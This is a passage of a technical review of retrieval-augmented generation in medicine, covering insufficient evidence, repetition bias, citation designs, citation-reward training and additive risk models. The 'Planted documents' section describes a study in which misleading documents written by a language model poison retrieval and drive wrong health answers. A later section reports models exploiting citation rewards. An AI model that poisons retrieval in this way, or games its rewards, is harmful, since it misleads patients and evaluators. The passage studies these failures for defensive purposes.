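A similarity search returns its top results even when the collection doesn't contain the answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of 300 questions for which the passages were insufficient. They also refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions that the passages did answer. Inadequate passages can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite a result from *Sufficient Context* (2024) in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

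A model can also be too strict about using only the retrieved passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model instructed to answer only from its context, and the model abstained in all 147 runs with true but off-topic passages. It was about six points more accurate with no context than with ordinary search results. Without context, it correctly answered that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with retrieved passages it replied that it didn't have enough information. Abstaining is probably the better failure for an audit, because the reader can see it.

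Passages close to the topic cause more trouble. *CLADE* (2026) reports that an accurate passage too general to settle the question can make a model answer when it should abstain. Vargas and Pedronette (2025), in *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs!*, give the example of someone asking whether lemon cures cancer. A standard search may favour passages that mention both lemon and cancer over those that report trial results.

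Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, measured this effect on biomedical claims. Their benchmark has 17,803 claims from five collections, with 1,752 set aside for testing. Each system had to label a claim as supported, contradicted or unaddressed (not settled by the evidence). The researchers searched PubMed once for each claim and stored the results, so every model received the same passages. They compared three inputs: the claim alone, the claim with the retrieved abstracts, and the claim with the reference evidence from its original collection. Scores are macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and has a maximum of 1.

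| Input | Biomedical classifiers | Language models giving only a label |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Claim and retrieved abstracts | 0.386 | 0.343 |
| Claim and reference evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

Both kinds of model did much better with the reference evidence, so they could use good evidence. But the search rarely found it, with a Recall@10 of only 22.4% for claims with a known source article. In three classifiers that Deka and Singh examined more closely, the retrieved text turned right predictions wrong at a rate of about 28%, and wrong predictions right at a rate of 14% to 16%.

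The results behind these averages differ widely between collections. On PubMedQA, where the questions are about biomedical abstracts, retrieval raised the language models' score from 0.118 to 0.502. On PUBHEALTH, which covers broader public-health claims and makes up more than half of the test set, retrieval lowered it from 0.257 to 0.224. About a third of the test claims shared evidence with the training data, but the main conclusions held when the researchers removed those claims.

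### When sources disagree or repeat each other

A search can also return plenty of evidence for only one side. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found that models given conflicting evidence often follow whatever agrees with their parametric memory, and also tend to follow the majority. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) introduced a dataset of controversial questions with documents on both sides. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, extended this work to groups of documents, which are closer to what a search returns. Naphade's dataset, GroupQA, pairs 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power is renewable, with 15,058 web documents. Naphade searched for both the affirmative and the negative form of each question, and kept the question only if each side had at least one document.

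In one experiment, Naphade gave models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer, and recorded whether the answer flipped. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single document. Paraphrases flipped the answer more often in all four models, including a Gemini 2.5 model (75.6% against 63.7%) and Llama-3.1-70B (69.8% against 62.9%). With only one or two documents, distinct documents flipped Llama's answer more often, but paraphrases did so as the number of documents grew.

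Naphade concludes that the models treat repetition as consensus. Some of the difference may come from the quality of the text, because a language model wrote the paraphrases while the distinct documents were paragraphs scraped from the web. One "opposing" document in the published sample is just an entry from a reference list. But *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) found a similar weakness in groups of AI agents, where the deciding model gave extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents. This error is a risk with hospital records because doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so ten notes saying "no history of bleeding" may all come from one interview.

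Order had a smaller effect in GroupQA. When Llama received one document for each side, it kept its initial answer 3.5 percentage points more often if the document supporting that answer came first. Starting with such a pair made models less likely to change their answer when given more documents, and reduced the effect of repetition. Asking the model which document influenced it most doesn't help much, since Llama identified the right one on only 26% of 200 questions.

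### Planted documents

Some documents are written to mislead. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested six models on 49 health questions with established answers, 27 about general treatments and 22 about COVID-19. In the main experiment, each model received one document with the question. The document was helpful, harmful (a real web page with the wrong answer) or planted (written by a language model to mislead). The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave the established answer to neutrally worded questions.

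| Document supplied | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Planted, most damaging type | 4.4% | 19.2% |

GPT-5, the newest model in the study, was not much safer on general health. It scored 43.4% with harmful documents and 2.6% with the most damaging type of planted document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that models do better on COVID-19 because developers put more effort into countering misinformation about it.

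Adding a helpful document restored some of the lost accuracy. On general health questions whose wording favoured the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored 1.7% when given only the most damaging type of planted document. When it was also given a helpful document, it scored 39.1% if the helpful one came first and 45.0% if it came second, a difference within the margin of error. When eight of the ten passages were helpful, accuracy was close to 100%.

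Ranking the passages did not protect against planted documents. When the researchers used a ranking model to select ten passages from all their documents, more than 90% of the selected passages were planted, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutrally worded general health questions correctly. However, more than three quarters of the documents were planted, a far larger share than an attacker could normally achieve. A hospital's own records are also harder to tamper with than the open web, which is another reason to prefer a narrow collection.

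### Checks that expose these failures

To measure what its search misses, a hospital needs test questions for which it already knows the right passages. A clinician can read a sample of complete records without the tool and list the facts that each prediction needs. Staff then run the search and count how many of those facts it finds. If it finds 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between about 83% and 94%. Storing the search results, as Deka and Singh did, helps show whether an error came from the search or the model. If the stored results include the needed passage and the answer is still wrong, the problem lies with the model.

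Large benchmarks contain too many documents for such complete reading. Their assessors usually judge only the documents that at least one of several search systems ranked highly, so a relevant document that every system missed never counts as a miss. Roberts and colleagues therefore describe measured recall as a rough upper bound. They expect language models to reduce the human assessment that hospitals need, but not to replace it. A test that checks for known sources can also be too harsh. On SciFact, one of Deka and Singh's five collections, the search never ranked the listed source article in its top ten, yet the retrieved text raised the language models' score from 0.291 to 0.486, possibly because other abstracts contained similar evidence.

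A second search can look for evidence against the prediction. For the 78-year-old, it would look for reasons to avoid a blood thinner, such as past bleeding or kidney failure. Naphade recommends retrieving dissenting documents, removing duplicates and shuffling the order. If the second search finds nothing, it may have missed the contrary evidence, but a log of the query shows an auditor what the system looked for. This search should stay within a vetted collection. Searching the open web for evidence that vaccines cause autism will return pages claiming that they do, and a single harmful document can be enough to mislead a model.

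The system can also abstain when the evidence is thin, but simply instructing it to do so is unreliable. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested such instructions on small models, in some cases by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The instruction works well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading, according to the summary of this result in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026).

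Chen and colleagues built a separate detector, RINSE, which reads the question and passages before the model answers. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state when it reads the question and passages together resembles its state when evidence is sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 50% for chance. The benefit was smaller when RINSE decided whether the 12 models should answer. The share of questions they answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when evidence was insufficient, but also from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) also lists the missing facts so that the system can search for them.

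A sufficiency detector would probably not flag the missing discharge letter. The cardiology note, the patient's age and the guideline appear sufficient to support a blood thinner, and nothing in them suggests a bleed. To find the gap, someone has to search for contrary evidence or compare the retrieved results with the full record.

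## Writing answers that cite their evidence

Even when the right passages are available, the order in which a system writes and cites limits what a citation can mean. If a model receives a passage only after writing its answer, the answer cannot depend on that passage.

### Adding sources after the answer

In the simplest design, the model answers from parametric memory, and software then searches the collection for a passage that resembles each sentence. This works with any model but requires an extra search for each sentence. Every citation points to a real document, as long as software attaches it rather than a language model working from memory. However, the answer doesn't depend on the cited document, so Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. Whether the passage supports the sentence depends on what the model remembers and how well the search matches it.

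*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) used this design as a baseline. It scored citations with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong and missing citations. On general-knowledge questions, the baseline scored 93.7 for citing the right documents, but it had only 1.6 documents per question to choose from. On biomedical questions, with five documents each, it scored 47.4 for the documents and 16.8 for the exact evidence within them.

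Other systems retrieve passages first, give them to the model as input, and add citations in a second pass after the model answers. The answer can draw on documents newer than the model's training data. But the second pass usually compares only the finished text with the passages, so there is no record of which passages the model used. Some methods look for this in the model's internal signals, such as attention, but *C²-Cite* (2026) points out that this takes more computation.

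Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes uses. They compared four methods that do this with four that cite while writing. Human annotators judged that the sources backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of the others. They also found citations that were invented or outside the reference collection in 37% and 41% of answers, respectively. These averages include methods without any retrieval, which probably accounts for part of the high rates. The methods also differed in more than timing, since the most elaborate one that cites afterwards also verifies its citations. None of the scores measures whether the answers depended on the sources they cite.

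### Citing while writing

Most systems retrieve evidence before they write. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 58% of the methods that use external evidence do this, while 18% search afterwards. The prompt typically numbers the passages and tells the model to cite a number after each claim. This needs only one pass, so it is fast and takes little compute.

Software can guarantee that each citation number matches a passage in the input, but coverage, support and dependence are up to the model. Because the model has the passage while writing, its answer can depend on that passage, but post-rationalization is also possible. On biomedical questions, Yeginbergen and colleagues found that 81.8% of citations from the two open models they tested pointed to the first two of the five documents, and that the models often left out citations when the question called for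 a yes or no.

### Choosing the evidence first

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, have the model choose its evidence before it writes anything. It starts by copying out relevant spans of text, and software drops any span that it can't find in the documents. The model then sorts the spans into clusters, one for each planned sentence. Finally it writes the sentences one at a time, choosing each new sentence *s*ᵢ₊₁ to maximise

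p(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁)

where *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ are the sentences so far and *C*ᵢ₊₁ is the next cluster. That cluster becomes the citation, so every sentence has one.

Human raters tested a faster version that plans and writes in a single call. On long-form questions, they found 94.4% of its sentences fully supported, compared with 87.6% for a baseline that cited whole documents while writing. Checking an answer took them 35 seconds instead of 59, because the cited text was about 45 times shorter. For summaries of several documents, checking time fell from 47 to 22 seconds, but the share of fully supported sentences also fell, from 89.3% to 79.9%. About 42% of the sentences that weren't fully supported had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the chosen span in the source.

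This happens because the model still has the surrounding document in its input when it writes, with the chosen spans marked. A designer could hide everything except the spans, but the model would still have its parametric memory. It may also select spans to fit an answer already stored in that memory, in which case the post-rationalization happens earlier. The design is slower because it needs several model calls, and a mistake in selecting spans can carry through to the answer.

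### Having software copy or check the quotes

Software can also ensure that quotations are genuine. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes how DeepMind's GopherCite system does this as it writes. The language model can use any token while writing a claim, but once it opens a quote, the software blocks every token that would not continue a run of text in one of the documents. The model still decides where the quote starts and ends.

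Yeginbergen and colleagues compared three ways to get quotes from two open models: asking for them in the prompt, restricting which tokens the model can generate, as GopherCite does, and replacing an inexact quote with the most similar text in the cited document. The table shows F1 scores for how well the quotes match the reference evidence.

| Model and questions | Prompt only | Restricted tokens | Nearest match |
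|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, biomedical | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, general knowledge | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, biomedical | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |

Restricting tokens guarantees exact wording, but the model sometimes fails to produce the required structure. The system then retries up to three times and discards the answer if it still fails. Replacing the quote corrects quotes that are almost right, but the reader then sees evidence that the software selected. Both methods lowered Gemma's score on the biomedical questions by about eight points.

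A less demanding option is to let the model write freely and compare each quote with its source afterwards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on clinical guidelines in *Verifiable by Construction*. Each citation names a section and contains a short quote, which the software looks up in that section. The software allows differences in formatting and an ellipsis in the middle of the quote, although an ellipsis could hide an exception. A genuine quote may also not fully support the claim. One leading model attached genuine quotes to 98% of its claims but fully supported only 37% of them.

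The strictest option is to build the answer from copied text. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) does this with more than 100,000 research papers in computational linguistics. The system cannot misquote a paper, but it can miss relevant passages. Its specially trained extraction model found 45% of the words that annotators had marked as relevant, and 65% of the words it selected were marked.

### One answer under three designs

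Suppose someone asks whether a 78-year-old with atrial fibrillation should take a blood thinner. Section 4 of an imaginary guideline contains the paragraph "Offer a blood thinner to people aged 75 or over with atrial fibrillation. Check first for previous serious bleeding." Under all three designs, the system answers "Yes, the guideline recommends a blood thinner at this age," but the evidence it gives the auditor depends on the design.

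| Design | Evidence attached | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, search afterwards | A link to section 4, which is three pages long | The section exists, and it did not influence the answer |
| Cite while writing | A link to the paragraph | The model had the paragraph in its input |
| Choose evidence first, with software checking the quote | "Offer a blood thinner to people aged 75 or over with atrial fibrillation." | The guideline contains these exact words, and the model selected them before writing |

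The short quote is the easiest to check, but it leaves out the warning about bleeding, so the system should also show the surrounding text.

### When the answer is right but the citations are not

When the cited passages don't support an answer, an auditor can't tell from this alone whether the answer is wrong. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes response failure from citation failure. In a response failure, no combination of the retrieved documents supports the answer, so better citations can't help. In a citation failure, the answer is valid and the retrieved documents contain the evidence, but the model doesn't cite all of it.

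In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The answer "1960" is a response failure. The answer "28 March 2004" with citations to documents 3 and 4 is correct and worth keeping, but it is a citation failure because the reader can't confirm from those documents that Kinshasa is the capital.

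Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark to measure citation failure separately, using four sets of questions with known answers and evidence, and gave the models about 20 documents per question. They measured the share of the necessary documents that each of 18 models cited, using only the questions the model answered correctly. When one document was enough, models with at least three billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. On questions that required a chain of two to four facts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited 87.0% of the necessary documents and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49.1%.

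On the harder questions, most models cited too few documents. They were more likely to cite the document that contained the words of the answer than those needed for earlier steps. A clinical system that did this would cite the guideline that recommends a drug but omit the kidney test showing that the patient qualifies for it.

The remedy that Buchmann and Gurevych propose combines three kinds of score for each document: the probability that the model assigns to citing it, the attention the model pays to it, and its similarity to the question and answer according to a search method. The combined score is a weighted sum,

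*M* = Σ *w*ᵢ *M*ᵢ + *b*

where *M*ᵢ are the separate scores, and the weights *w*ᵢ and constant *b* come from examples with known evidence. The system cites the documents with the highest totals.

In tests on six open models, the combination improved on the models' own citations by at least 5% on average. This gain is relative, so a 5% improvement would raise a score of 60% to 63%. Attention alone gave a gain of at least 10% on two other sets of documents, scientific papers and government reports. However, for two of the larger Qwen models, the model's own citations beat every other single method on the main benchmark. The experiments also fixed the number of documents to cite, which a working system would have to determine.

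The method requires access to the model's internals and usually an extra pass through the model, but it doesn't require retraining the model itself. It is meant to find documents that let a reader verify the answer, even if the model could have produced it without them. A better score is therefore evidence that the documents support the answer, not that the model relied on them.

### Training models to cite

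Developers can also train models to cite well. Two early systems, OpenAI's WebGPT and GopherCite, learned from human preferences between answers. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) explain in *MedAgent-R1* that this training did not reward the use of evidence separately from the quality of the answer. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, scores citations, and Slobodkin and colleagues took their baseline from it. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) trained models to prefer answers that quote more from trusted text such as Wikipedia, which increased quoting by up to 130%. These models quote from parametric memory, so someone still has to locate the source.

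Most recent work uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In a widely used version, the influence of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

where *R* is the reward and the mean covers all attempts at the same question. If the program rewards only correct answers, the model has no incentive to use its sources, and in one medical test such training nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims.

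Chen, Zhang and Cai therefore give no credit for a correct answer unless its evidence holds up. Their reward is

*R* = *a* · *g* + 0.5 *f* + 0.2 *v* + 0.1 *c*

Here *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, scores each claim against the passages it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, *f* is the average score and *g* is 1. Otherwise, *f* is −0.5 and *g* is 0. The term *v* rewards relevant searches, and *c* penalises large numbers of them, because a model could otherwise cite many passages to raise the chance that one fits. Without these two smaller terms, a correct answer with an average score of 0.9 earns 1.45, while a correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25. Removing *g* but keeping *f* raised the share of unsupported claims from 4.7% to 12.8%.

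Other researchers reward different parts of the process:

- Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, add a small reward when the model's reasoning uses the text it has just retrieved.
- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, make the model list its evidence before reasoning, and reward it for listing the right documents and for reasoning that stays within them.
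- Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, split each question into about ten facts, and count a fact only if the cited pages support it and it connects to the final answer.
- Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, reward the model when its answer matches the source it says it used.
- *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward that gives a claim full credit for full support and half credit for partial support, and also checks that each citation points to a stored snippet.

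The next table gives results for five of these methods. Liu and colleagues use the model before training as their baseline, and the others use a model trained mainly to give correct answers.

| Study | Correct answers | Use of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, average of seven question sets | 43.1% → 44.7% | Reasoning that uses the retrieved text: 60.8% → 69.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, hardest question set | 35.8% → 53.1% | Reasoning judged consistent and supported: 58.5% → 83.9% |
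| Zhang, Lv and colleagues, difficult web searches | 18.9% → 24.8% | Supported and connected facts, out of about ten: 4.0 → 5.2 |
| Chen, Zhang and Cai, medical questions | 74.6% → 75.1% | Unsupported claims: 31.8% → 4.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, average of seven question sets | 37.2% → 41.4% | Fabricated evidence: 16.0% → about 4% |

Rewarding the use of evidence did not make answers less accurate in any of these comparisons, although the gains were sometimes small. Model size also matters, since the smallest model that Liu and colleagues trained, with half a billion parameters, still got almost every question wrong.

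The evidence scores are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues measured their gain with the model that had supplied the reward, and Liu and colleagues also tested with their training judge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what that judge scores highly. Chen, Zhang and Cai's result is more convincing because they used a different judge for the final test and had physicians check its verdicts.

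Models can also exploit the rewards. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded evidence from the start of training, the evidence score rose to 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They got better answers by rewarding only accuracy at first and phasing in the evidence reward later. Zhang, Lv and colleagues found that without the requirement to connect facts to the answer, their agents found people or places that fitted single facts but had nothing to do with the question.

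Rewarding a model when its evidence supports its answer does not ensure that the answer depends on that evidence, as Chen, Zhang and Cai acknowledge about their own method. Huang and colleagues come closer by separating retrieved information from the model's memory. Each time the model searches, it also answers the same query from parametric memory, without access to its earlier reasoning. It then receives both results and has to declare which one it relies on. This declaration resembles the "model memory" label that Wallat and colleagues suggested. But the reward checks only whether the answer agrees with the declared source. If the model's memory and the retrieved page both give Berlin as the capital of Germany, either declaration will pass.

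## Computing a prediction from separately scored evidence

When a system estimates a patient's risk of stroke at 30%, citations can support the facts about her but not the step from those facts to the number. Designers can make that step visible by restricting the system to a simple average or sum of separately scored pieces of evidence. Anyone can then recompute the prediction and see how much it would change without a given piece.

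### Averaging the outcomes of similar patients

The simplest method of this kind is nearest-neighbour prediction. The system stores past cases with known outcomes, finds those most similar to the new case, and averages their outcomes. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, write the general form as

ŷ(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *K*(*x*, *x*ⱼ)

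Here *x* is the new case, *x*ᵢ is a past case, *y*ᵢ is its outcome (1 for a stroke, 0 for none) and *K* measures how similar two cases are. In the most common version, the *k* most similar cases each get a weight of 1/*k* and all others get 0. If 30 of the 100 most similar patients had a stroke, the estimate is 30%. An auditor can open those 100 records, confirm the outcomes and redo the division. If one of the strokes turns out to be a coding error, the estimate becomes 29%.

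This also shows how rough the estimate is. Even if the 100 patients are a fair sample of people like her, 30 strokes in 100 is consistent with a true rate of about 22% to 40%.

It is harder to check why the system chose those 100 patients. *K* may be a plain distance between ages and blood pressures, or something a neural network learned, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out. Miftachov and colleagues use a learned measure. They take a network pre-trained on tables of data and replace its opaque last step with the weighted average above. On 55 datasets, their model performed about as well as existing models of this type. But the network uses the past cases and their outcomes to compute similarity, so deleting one past case can change the weights of all the others.

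Miftachov and colleagues also measure how many cases a reader would have to inspect, using the perplexity of the weights, exp(−Σ *w*ᵢ ln *w*ᵢ), which equals *k* when *k* cases share the weight equally. An average over 5,000 patients is as exact as one over ten, but it involves too many records for a reader to check.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *NECA*, applied the method to intensive care. They describe each patient's first six hours with 27 indicators of abnormality, find the 100 most similar past patients, and calculate what fraction of them developed a given problem within *H* hours after that:

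*z*(*H*) = (number of the 100 with a recorded problem by hour *H*) / 100

They do this for 6, 12, 24 and 42 hours and add the four fractions to the inputs of an ordinary prediction model. Average performance improved in tests with seven kinds of model and four kinds of problem, including kidney and neurological problems. The largest gain was for neurological problems, where the area under the precision-recall curve (maximum 1) rose from 0.461 to 0.557 on one dataset. Some of the gains may be overstated. In the other dataset, for example, records from different admissions of the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

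A doctor can check the four fractions, but the final risk comes from a model that combines them with everything else it receives. One of the seven models contains 900 decision trees. *Generalization through Memorization* (2019) describes a language model with a similar division, although there the shares are explicit:

p(*y* | *x*) = λ · p_neighbours(*y* | *x*) + (1 − λ) · p_model(*y* | *x*)

If λ is 0.25, a quarter of the probability comes from retrieved examples and the rest from parametric memory.

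### Scoring each piece of evidence alone

Nearest-neighbour prediction explains a patient's risk by comparison with other patients, but a doctor usually wants to know which facts about this patient matter. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that scores each such fact. The system uses notes from before the diagnosis was certain to estimate whether an intensive-care patient will be diagnosed with cancer, pneumonia or pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs).

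A language model first reads each earlier note and answers whether it contains evidence of a condition or risk factor from a prepared list. If the answer is yes, a second prompt asks it to write out the evidence as a short snippet. A smaller neural network then scores every snippet for each diagnosis without seeing the other snippets. A positive score raises the risk and a negative one lowers it. Finally, the system averages the scores and adds the average to a number that represents the base rate:

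p = σ( *b* + (*s*₁ + … + *s*_E) / *E* )

*E* is the number of snippets, *s*₁ to *s*_E are their scores, and σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts the total to a probability. The constant *b* is ln(prevalence / (1 − prevalence)), so the probability equals the prevalence when the average score is zero.

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, which makes *b* about −2.2. The system finds three snippets for a new patient: a cough with fever (+2.4), a raised white cell count (+1.2) and a clear chest X-ray (−0.6). Their average is +1.0. Adding this to *b* gives −1.2, so the predicted probability of pneumonia is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The table shows how the prediction changes when the evidence changes.

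| Snippets | Average score | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| All three | +1.0 | 23% |
| Without the X-ray | +1.8 | 40% |
| All three, plus an irrelevant one scored 0 | +0.75 | 19% |
| All three, with the cough entered twice | +1.35 | 30% |

The third row shows that a snippet with a score of 0 still changes the estimate, although it should make no difference. The system divides by the number of snippets, so each irrelevant one pulls the estimate back towards 10%. A patient's estimated risk therefore depends partly on how much irrelevant text the language model extracts from her notes.

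Additive models usually sum the scores instead, but McInerney and colleagues found that averaging worked better because the number of snippets varied so much. With the same scores, a sum would give 69%, and the irrelevant snippet would have no effect. But summing is more vulnerable to repetition, and entering the cough twice would raise the estimate to 96%. Hospital notes contain a lot of copied text, so duplicates can distort the estimate under either method unless someone removes them.

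The system also shows the risk that each snippet would produce alone. For the cough, the most prominent piece of evidence, this is 55%, while the patient's overall risk is 23%, and a doctor may wonder which figure to believe. McInerney and colleagues noticed that the single-snippet figures looked inflated, and suggest this may be because strong snippets have to offset the many weak ones in the average. They advised the clinicians in their study to focus mostly on whether a snippet raised or lowered the risk.

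A hospital where pneumonia is rarer can adjust the model by changing only *b*. At a prevalence of 5%, the same three snippets give a 13% probability of pneumonia. The adjustment assumes that a cough with fever is equally strong evidence at both hospitals.

A model that scores snippets separately can't represent interactions between them. For example, a blood thinner and a recent bleed are more worrying together than their separate scores would suggest. Even so, given the same snippets, the additive model predicted about as well as neural networks that processed them all together. Using snippets instead of the full notes reduced accuracy somewhat.

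### How clinicians rated the snippets

McInerney and colleagues asked four clinicians to assess the system on 24 cases. The clinicians spent about three minutes on each patient's record, estimated how likely each diagnosis was, and then rated the system's top snippets. They rated 37.8% of the snippets useful or very useful, compared with 24.2% for a version that ranked snippets by the language model's confidence instead of by their scores, and 25.6% for a version that used raw sentences from the notes. Each percentage comes from fewer than 60 snippets, so the differences are uncertain.

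Clinicians changed their estimates in seven cases. In two of these, they raised the likelihood of a condition that did appear later in the record. For example, after reading a snippet that reported atrial fibrillation with a fast heartbeat and a risk of pulmonary oedema, the clinician moved pulmonary oedema from "unlikely" to "somewhat likely". In the other five cases, the condition did not appear later, and most of these changes were also increases. The evidence may therefore lead doctors to miss fewer diagnoses but raise more false alarms, though seven cases are too few to establish this.

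The snippets are also not always true. The language model had reworded 42 of the 108 snippets in the study, and a clinician who compared these with the original notes found that five were wholly or partly invented. The study's clinicians had rated three of these five useful. One invented snippet described a bleeding lesion in the colon, although the note recorded that the patient no longer had it. Requiring exact quotations would prevent invented wording, but a quotation can still leave out words that change the meaning, such as "no longer".

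A neural network produces the scores. The additive formula guarantees that the cough snippet affected the estimate, and by exactly how much, but not that +2.4 is a reasonable score. The network may have assigned that score because the snippet's wording is common on a ward with many pneumonia patients. Someone still has to check that the note supports each snippet and that each score is reasonable.

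### Letting a neural network combine the evidence

Many systems retrieve evidence for a risk estimate but process it all together in a neural network, which makes the effect of each piece harder to determine. *General-Purpose Retrieval-Enhanced Medical Prediction Model Using Near-Infinite History* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that scores every event in a patient's record for importance and keeps the highest-scoring ones. During part of the training, the system predicts from each event separately and adds up the predictions, weighted by importance. In use, however, a second network processes all the selected events together, so the importance scores show why the system selected an event but not how much that event changed the prediction.

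*Literature-Augmented Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2021) describes a system that searches for published studies relevant to an intensive-care patient and combines them with the patient's admission notes. It compares two methods, averaging the studies before making a prediction and treating each study as a vote. Voting is closer to an additive model, because a reader can see which outcome each study supported. The results varied between tasks, with gains in precision among the system's most confident predictions.

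Jeon, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, retrieve similar patients. They compare the set *A* of diagnoses, procedures and drugs from one patient's recent visits with the corresponding set *B* for another:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = (items in both sets) / (items in either set)

If two patients have eight distinct items between them and share three, their similarity is 0.375. The system writes a prompt describing the five patients most similar to the current one, and adds passages from her own notes and paths through a medical knowledge graph that show how her illness may have developed. A language model then predicts whether she will die and, in a separate task, whether she will be readmitted within 15 days.

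On MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records, the full system identified 71.3% of the patients who died, compared with 50.5% without the similar patients. The similar patients therefore helped on average, although using more than five made the results worse. But the model outputs only yes or no, so a doctor can't tell how much any of the five similar patients contributed to a particular prediction.

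Hou, Fang and Wang (2026) found in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* that retrieval can also make predictions worse. When they gave a large language model retrieved medical knowledge along with a patient's record, its macro-F1 score for predicting death fell from 58.3 to 37.7 out of 100. Adding two similar patients, one who had died and one who had survived, raised the score to 52.8, still below the score without retrieval.

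Their other design divides the work among several models. One compares the patient with the similar patient who died, another compares her with the one who survived, and a third combines their reports into a risk estimate. In a test on 100 patients, Hou and colleagues replaced only the third model with a smaller one, keeping the retrieval method and the similar patients the same. The share of deaths that the system flagged rose from 13.0% to 64.8%, while the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged fell from 80.4% to 50.0%. Who counted as high-risk therefore depended largely on the model that combined the evidence. An additive model instead combines the evidence with a formula that an auditor can read.

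### Named concepts in clinical-trial protocols

Two systems from November 2026 are designed to keep predictions open to inspection while using stronger models. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) predicts what will happen in clinical trials from their protocols, the documents that describe each trial before it starts. The main task is to predict whether a trial will be completed or stopped early. The other four tasks concern serious side effects, duration, number of participants and dropout.

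Shen starts with a small open language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each feature, a language model sees text that activates it and text that doesn't, then proposes a name. Another model receives only the name and has to pick out new passages that activate the feature. Of 11,082 named features, 1,772 passed this test, and Shen calls these concepts. One concept is "histological or cytological confirmation of cancer", meaning that a laboratory has confirmed the cancer from tissue or cells.

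The next step is an additive model fitted to 6,000 past trials:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ *z*ⱼ

where *z*ⱼ is 1 if concept *j* appears in the protocol and 0 if it doesn't. The fitting method sets most of the weights to zero, leaving 162 concepts for the completion task. Each concept that is present multiplies the odds by e raised to the power *w*ⱼ. A weight of 0.5, for example, multiplies them by about 1.65, which would move an even chance to 62%. This model sums instead of averaging, so an irrelevant concept with a weight of zero has no effect. The system can display each factor next to the passage where the concept is most active.

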